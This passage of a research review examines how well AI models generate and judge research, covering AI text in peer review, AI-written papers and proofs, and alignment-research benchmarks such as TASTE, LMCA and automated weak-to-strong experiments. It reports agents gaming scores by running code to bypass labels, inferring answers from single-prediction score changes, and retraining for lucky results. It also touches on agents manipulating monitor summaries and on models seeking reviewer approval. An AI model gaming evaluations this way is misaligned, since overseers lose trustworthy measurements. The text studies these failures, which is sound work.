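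The policy therefore made almost no difference to decisions. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the models themselves, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the other policy said they had used one in a way that policy did not allow. The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs to catch reviewers who gave a paper to a model, but these flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. A detector of AI-written text classed just 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers.

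A rough calculation suggests the experiment could have missed an effect of up to half a point, in either direction, on reviews containing AI text. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the other policy. If the policy affects scores only through the extra 13% of reviews that contain AI text, dividing the confidence interval by 0.13 gives the possible effect on each of those reviews. Reported use differed much more, at 22.5% and 91.5%, so the same calculation limits the average effect of any use to about 0.1 points. So using a model for tasks like polishing probably changes scores very little, but letting it write much of the review might change them considerably.

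### Reviews that repeat each other

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) suggests that reviews of the same paper are becoming less independent. Gusev used a model to extract each criticism from nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews and match those that describe the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of criticisms they share, divided by the number in the review with fewer. If one review has six criticisms, the other has eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

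The average overlap rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. A third review still added 5.5 new problems to those in the first two, down from 6.1 the year before. Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, ICML and some journals.

Models seem to be part of the reason. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording could make criticisms easier to match, but when Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews from an outline of their points, overlap rose by only 0.9 points. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers take ideas from a model and write them up themselves. The exact levels are uncertain because models matched the criticisms and only other models checked the matches.

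Reviewers' scores have not become more alike in the same way. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between first-round ICLR scores fell from 2023 to 2027. Reviewers may be getting similar lists of problems from models and disagreeing about how much they matter, though neither study tested this.

Both findings make recent human reviews a worse standard for testing model judges. If nearly half of the reviews written under a ban on AI use contain AI text, a model that matches the conference record is partly matching other models. The usual baseline, how well a second human reviewer agrees with the first, has the same problem. If the reviewers of a paper repeat each other's criticisms, three reviews contain fewer than three independent opinions, and a model that raises the most common criticisms will seem to agree with people more than it does.

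Older reviews only partly solve this problem. Almost all reviews from before 2023 are free of AI text, but current models may have memorised them. Researchers who want a clean human standard may have to collect new reviews under supervision, or use planted errors and later outcomes instead.

### Papers written by AI systems

Models wrote all the code and text of Gusev's paper, while Gusev supplied the idea, outlined the experiments and supervised. Other researchers have tried to automate the whole process, including the choice of idea.

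The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Its 2024 version included an automated reviewer, based on GPT-4o, to grade the system's own papers (*The AI Scientist*, 2024). When outside researchers tried the system for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the reviewer rejected all seven papers the system wrote. These rejections are weak evidence about the papers' quality, because the reviewer also rejected nine out of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

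Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, submitted three papers by a later version of the system to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper passed review with a score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), it was about unexpected obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalise. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the researchers had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

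The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical workshop papers were submitted, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the system's papers were typical or worse. Yamada and colleagues did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the ideas fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

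The same system did better as a judge. On ICLR papers from 2025, its newer reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones. Yamada and colleagues calculate the same figure for the human committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and accepted about a sixth of those the other rejected. The automated reviewer instead rejected about a sixth of the accepted papers and accepted about half of the rejected ones, so a conference that relied on it would let in far too many papers.

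Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three models reviewed the 253 complete submissions, human experts assessed the 79 that scored highest, and the organisers accepted 48.

Most of these papers had substantial human help. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. About seven of those 59 submissions (12%) were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. This gap could be due to chance. *The Denario project* (2025), whose own system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts only five of them as fully AI-generated.

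Models also decided which papers the human experts saw, but the models agreed poorly with one another. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper showed only favourable results. More than half of the submissions had at least one reference that an automatic search could not find.

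These results suggest that the AI systems of 2025 could write papers good enough for a lenient workshop or a conference designed for them. A newer model, Opus 4.8, did not clearly do better by main-conference standards: Kirgis and colleagues' graders firmly rejected both of its papers in 2026.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Models have produced mathematical research of the highest significance. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that computing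 cost an average of $100 to $1,000 per result.

One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems where a solution must satisfy many constraints at once. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz says the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code, and that the paper is so badly written that nobody can read it without AI help.

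A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the number of primes follows a known formula. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

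The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. As Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This is usually much easier than checking the proof. For an earlier OpenAI result about the same function, for example, the formal statement is nine lines long and the paper is 199 pages.

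Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

These results show that models can generate research of the greatest significance, but they are much weaker evidence on whether models can recognise it, because people had already largely decided what was significant.

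Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have since written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if it is true. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the Unique Games Conjecture an iconic question, and experts were racing to publish their own progress on it when rumours of OpenAI's proof spread. In November, an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that he and Ambainis posed it in 2009 and proved that, if true, it would rule out a large class of quantum speedups. In each case, people had explained why an answer would be important before a model found one.

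Novelty was also easy to establish, because any correct solution to a famous open problem is new. For proofs in Lean, a program can check soundness. The model still had to find the proof, and for the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years. But it did not have to decide whether the problem was worth the effort.

The checker also makes a low success rate acceptable. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%. Suppose it had written a convincing argument for every problem, and the only check was a judge that was 90% accurate on both right and wrong arguments. The judge would accept 211 correct arguments and 377 wrong ones, so almost two thirds of what it accepted would be wrong. A perfect checker would accept only the 234 correct ones. Most research has no such checker, so a generator with the same success rate would be much less useful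 there.

Tests of mathematical ability often divide the work in the same way. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians propose unsolved problems and an editorial board decides whether they are notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the set includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check. A model can therefore get a top score without judging a problem's importance.

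Models do make some choices of their own. While searching for a proof, they have to decide which intermediate results are worth pursuing, and the question did not mention the strange code used in the Unique Games proof. The closest case to choosing a result is an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude failed to find a proof but found something else. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first, then offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognised that an unplanned result might be worth publishing, though someone else had chosen the famous problem it was working on.

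The importance of a proof is also harder to judge than the importance of the problem it solves. Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics. Most already believed the hypothesis was true, so much of the value lies in the ideas behind the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Williams writes that nobody can yet tell whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Programs confirmed within a day that the proof was sound, but judging the importance of its ideas may take months.

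Experts can also rate the same result high on one quality and low on another. OpenAI's earlier result about the zeta function was the first to rule out zeros in a whole strip of the region where they had remained possible. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented, but they quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, because the paper mainly combines two existing methods.

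### The dispute over an enzyme system

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish even that a finding is new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

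Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than the company suggested. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Two groups searching the same kind of data can also find the same thing independently.

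The dispute involves two easily confused claims: that the enzyme system was new to the literature, and that Claude found it largely by itself. The first can be true even if another team had already found the system but not published it. A literature search can test only that claim. The second depends on what information the model had and how much people steered it, so outsiders would need records of the agents' instructions and searches, and of any relevant material in Claude's training data, to test it.

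The importance of the finding was also unclear, because in early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Nobody had been looking for it either, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a question that mathematicians had been asking for 167 years.

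## Tests on alignment research

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested models on alignment research, and the results depended heavily on the type of work. Models did very well when they could run experiments and a benchmark scored the results. They were fairly good at rating written arguments, but little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

### How TASTE works

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They built the test in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.

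Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It first read 93 human-written proposals for the fellowship and worked out questions that could have led to them. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in deployment. For each of 45 questions, Claude wrote 80 proposals, and a series of filters, mostly models, cut these down to three. This left 135 proposals of a few hundred words each.

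Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals, four to each question. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, the researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and could then revise their scores and confidence ratings. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

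### What discussion changed

The two pairs discussed each question separately, so Baig and colleagues could use one pair to check the other. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
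| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was higher only for the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, which matched the other pair's 68% of the time, compared with 53% for all preferences before discussion. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so the true figure could be from about 56% to 80%. It is also the highest of the eight figures in the table, so luck may have contributed.

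Discussion may have helped by exposing simple mistakes. A model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct either mistake. Disagreements are harder to settle when researchers have different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise (23%), or weigh importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%). Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so discussion did more than pool two opinions.

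For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They included pairs of proposals for different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and they treated that researcher's preference in each pair as the right answer.

Other researchers' scores agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time, though the estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38.

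### How the models did

Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, got 60% of the pairs right. Kimi K3 got 59%, the average of all 19 models was 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

Even Fable's result is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, the best of 19 random guessers would also be right about 60% of the time. But Fable's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals for different questions, which is harder to explain by luck.

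The ranking of the models means little because it changed with the question. When the main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's choice, Fable scored 60%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, Opus 5 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 both scored 62%, while Fable stayed at 60%.

The comparison also gives people an advantage, because the 77% describes researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, researchers' strongly confident preferences with the same two-point gap matched other researchers' scores 59% of the time for proposals on different questions, and 46% for proposals on the same question. The models therefore do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, but they may not do worse than a researcher working alone for a few minutes.

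### Order effects and literal answers

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by 4 to 25 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Part of this change is inconsistency between repeated judgments, since Qwen3.7-Max, which changed the most, also shifted by 16 points when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Averaging over both orders did not fully solve the problem, because the models that changed more still tended to be less accurate.

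The models also paid too much attention to the question behind each proposal. The instructions told researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all of them did so well enough. But a classifier found that models based 42% of their choices between proposals for the same question mainly on this, compared with 5% for different questions. Baig and colleagues therefore also tested the models with the questions hidden:

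| | Different questions (74 pairs), question shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question (18 pairs), question shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Average of 19 models | 54% | 54% | 33% | 47% |
| Other researchers | 76% | – | 82% | – |

An average of 33% is worse than guessing, so the models shared a tendency to pick the proposals that the researchers liked less. Perhaps they favored the proposal that followed the question most literally, which also tends to be the least original. In one discussion, a researcher disliked a proposal because it was "just executing the prompt".

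A model with 60% accuracy would be worth using to pick the best of several proposals for one project, but only if it were that accurate when comparing proposals for the same question. Hiding the question removed the models' harmful preference but left their accuracy at about chance. With only 18 pairs, a moderately good judge could also score that low.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings did not reliably help either. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

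### Novelty predicts expert preferences better than importance does

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (easier for a two-person team to complete) and which was more novel. They then correlated these answers with the models' own overall preferences and with the researchers' preferences:

| Model | Importance: own choice | Importance: researchers' choice | Tractability: own choice | Tractability: researchers' choice | Novelty: own choice | Novelty: researchers' choice |
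|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −0.34 | −0.36 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.44 | −0.42 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated more important, but their importance scores barely tracked the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty scores tracked those preferences much better (0.36 to 0.51), but the models hardly used novelty when choosing. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, always choosing the proposal a model rated more novel would match the researchers 65% to 72% of the time, which is better than any model did on the main test. But this pattern comes from the same 92 pairs, so it needs testing on new ones.

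The researchers preferred proposals that models considered more novel and less tractable, but this may reflect the scoring instructions more than anything about research. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, so an unusual proposal was almost bound to score higher. The researchers were also told to penalise proposals that repeated well-known work and to forgive proposals that were too large for the fellowship.

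The low correlations for importance also don't prove that models judge importance badly. The researchers didn't score importance separately, so the models could have judged it correctly while the researchers cared more about something else.

### Models as authors of safety proposals

The researchers' scores are also evidence of how well Claude Opus 4.6 generates proposals. Of the 1,071 overall scores they gave, 51% were 3 or higher, where 3 meant the level of a participant in a research fellowship. Only 2% were 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. These proposals were not typical of the model's output, because the filters had reduced 80 proposals per question to three, and one filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones.

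Baig and colleagues also compared the system's proposals directly with reworded human ones, and each side won about half the time. The researchers who voted agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split may reflect noise in their votes and does not show that the proposals were equally good. The system's proposals also did no better than those Opus 4.6 wrote without the elaborate filtering. These comparisons had no discussion stage or confidence ratings, and writing both sets in a similar style may have put the human proposals at a disadvantage.

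In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier system in the fellowship's real selection process. They didn't tell the people ranking the proposals that a model had written these two, and nobody noticed. The two competed against proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and the UK AI Security Institute. One, to test which reasoning formats make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers, came last. The other, to test whether an AI agent could manipulate the summaries that a monitoring system relies on, came 37th out of 74.

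Two proposals are far too few to measure the system's typical quality, and Baig and colleagues picked these two from 40. The results do show that a model can write a safety proposal that experts rank in the middle of a group of strong human proposals.

For proposals of this kind, generation looks somewhat stronger than judgment. Models have written proposals that experts rate at a fellowship participant's level, but their accuracy at choosing between proposals is close to chance. The evidence on judgment is a little firmer, because researchers also beat models at spotting unsound proposals in *SoundnessBench*.

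### Rating arguments about conceptual questions

Some alignment research is conceptual, meaning people assess it mainly by argument because no experiment or proof can settle it. One example is the question of how an AI system should act when it interacts with copies of itself. Experts often disagree on such questions but may still agree on whether a particular argument is good.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item has a text defending a position, along with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 overall and on qualities such as correctness, clarity, how central its target is to the position, and how strongly it attacks that target.

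One text is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that he morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

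The experts agreed with one another more closely than with the models of the time. A colleague's ratings of 209 critiques had an average error of 0.139 against those of Cooper, the main rater, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. In a smaller test, up to six people rated each of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing and revising their ratings. They ended up within 0.3 points of one another on nearly all the critiques that had caused large disagreements. They sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true.

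This agreement may not extend to the wider field. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and the other raters were mostly her collaborators on the dataset. A model could also score well partly by recognising style, because model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong.

LMCA now contains 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would probably score only about 85.

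Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should never consider "A and B" more likely than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, where guessing gets 40% right according to Epoch AI. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each. Since a model could in principle score 100 on the other two, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

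0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1, and the leading models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024. The index partly reflects abilities other than judging arguments, and Fable 5 already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. But the two tests other than LMCA can contribute at most 40 points, so a score of 73.6 requires a correlation of at least 0.56 between Opus 5's LMCA ratings and the experts'.

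Opus 5 was the best model on this index but got only 51% on the main version of TASTE. One plausible reason is that the flaw in a bad argument is usually visible in the text, while a proposal's value depends on experiments that nobody has run. LMCA's raters also labeled critiques using a detailed rubric for each quality, and sometimes spent 5 to 15 minutes on a single short one. The researchers who labeled TASTE's proposals had about ten minutes for a whole proposal and agreed with each other much less.

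There is little evidence on how well models write such arguments. Cooper and colleagues can have one model write a new critique and another rate it using rated examples. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index does not include any yet. In the 2025 version of the dataset, about half of the critiques came from models. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes made a correct point and then showed in the next sentences that they had not understood it. However, they had chosen some of these critiques because model judges disagreed about them, so the set is not a fair sample of what models write. Models seem better at judging conceptual research than at generating it, but mostly because nobody has measured generation properly.

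### Training a strong model with a weak one

Generation looks strongest when a computer can score the result. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, and the researcher must use these imperfect labels to train a stronger model. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

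recovered gap = (strong model trained with the method − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their results, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Some of their methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all the examples, and scored 0.68.

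The comparison is uneven because the two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents worked for far longer and could score unlimited attempts on the test data. A fairer test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could be noise.

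The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the code task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents kept finding new tricks after each fix.

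### Fixing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to develop training methods for a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

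Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark score doesn't improve.

The agents' top methods improved the models on all ten problems and on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate tests, another model held conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every problem.

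For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop their methods. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 tested methods.

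A second experiment is more informative about whether humans or agents have better ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers' ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage on these problems.

Wen and colleagues had found that human guidance helped. Their agents made much faster progress when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. The two results may be compatible, since those directions were deliberately vague and served mainly to make the agents explore different ideas. Chen and colleagues instead supplied specific ideas, and all their agents had already read a survey of earlier methods. These agents still converged, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were of the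 same basic type.

Novelty was a less reliable guide here than in TASTE. When agents could only test methods that a model judge rated as novel, they did as well as or better than before on the benchmarks. In the provocative conversations, though, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker than it sounds, because the check for lost abilities only caught drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating.

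In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet had optimised its data for the same kind of test conversations used to compute the score, so the two versions may differ more in other situations.

### Experiments in place of judgment

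On problems with a measurable score, models are better at generating ideas than judging them, and agents can do well without much judgment. Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is plausible for these two studies, where an agent could easily try an idea and get a fairly reliable score. Generating more ideas would not help with proposals that take months to carry out, or with conceptual questions that have no score.

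Wen and colleagues' early trials support this explanation. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before running any experiments, the results were much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents that could first run small experiments usually abandoned such ideas early. The researchers' own judgment was also unreliable, because the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

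## What this implies for models as critics of alignment research

When a problem has a reliable score, alignment researchers can judge work on it mostly by running experiments. For other problems, somebody has to read the work and decide whether it is right. If models write most of that work, people won't have time to read it all closely, so models will have to help check it.

### Leike's argument

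Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) makes an influential case for this plan. Leike, then at OpenAI, thought people only had to build an automated researcher that makes faster alignment progress than they can, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. They could then spend their own time checking its work.

The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, which Leike argued is true in many areas. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. But buyers need laboratory equipment to tell whether a food supplement works, and that market is full of poor products. And if code is too risky to run, finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it may take longer than rewriting the program.

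For research, the main evidence was the NeurIPS consistency experiment. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the two committees agreed on 77% of acceptance decisions, and on 94% of decisions about which papers deserved special presentation. Both percentages are high mainly because both committees said no to most papers. Two committees that picked 29 and 25 papers at random out of 882 for special presentation would also agree on 94%. On acceptance, the real committees agreed more often than chance, so the reviews carry some information about a paper's merit, though perhaps not enough to rely on.

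Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince others that it worked. This is a fair reply to people who distrust evaluation but trust human research. However, people may also be too easy to convince, in which case bad solutions would spread as readily as good ones.

### Whether easier is easy enough

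Evaluation can be easier than generation and still too hard for the plan to help much. Suppose a piece of research takes 1,000 hours to produce. A team that only checks research can oversee 83 times as much work as it could produce if a proper check takes 12 hours, but only twice as much if a proper check takes 500 hours.

Researchers may underestimate how long it takes to check a paper because they remember the bad ones they dismissed within an hour. It takes longer to tell a good paper from an excellent one, or from one with a subtle error, and sometimes nobody can tell until others have tried to build on the result. Psychologists, for example, spent years following up findings that later failed to replicate.

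Some mistakes do little harm, though. Models can pursue many directions at once, so approving a worthless result wastes some computing time, and follow-up work will often expose the mistake. But wrongly approving a claim that a new system is safe could be catastrophic.

### Arguments that persuade too easily

Informal arguments can convince experts and still be wrong. Some ciphers looked secure until somebody found an attack. Those early judgments were unreliable even though it is easier to recognise a good cipher, or to follow an attack someone else has found, than to invent either. Much of the work behind AES, a widely used cipher, went into learning which attacks a cipher has to resist.

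The danger grows when an author, human or model, aims for approval. Most possible alignment proposals that look good to a reviewer would not work, so a system that searches for approval seems likely to find a bad one. This argument is too strong as it stands, because it applies equally to human authors, and many of their persuasive proposals are good. The outcome also depends on how thorough the review is. Fooling the reviewer is probably easier than doing good work when the review takes ten minutes, but good work may be the easier way to pass when well-informed critics have months to look for flaws.

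Reviewers of human work also know something about its author. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have made it up. Similarly, a manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss deliberately hidden ones, and that is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee.

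People have less evidence of this kind about models, and a model critic that reads only the finished paper has none. Researchers could therefore also give the critic a record of everything the author tried. In the weak-to-strong experiment, for example, some agents worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time. Their final scores looked like those of a legitimate method, but a critic could have spotted the trick in a log of their attempts.

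### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics, people also have to judge whether an experiment was informative or a hypothesis fits the data, but they can check their judgment against experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and people have a poor record of settling disagreements about either.

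Research can be abstract without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was abstract, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. In alignment, measuring whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic is empirical work, while describing a new way AI systems might escape control is conceptual. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because somebody has to judge what many different experiments show together.

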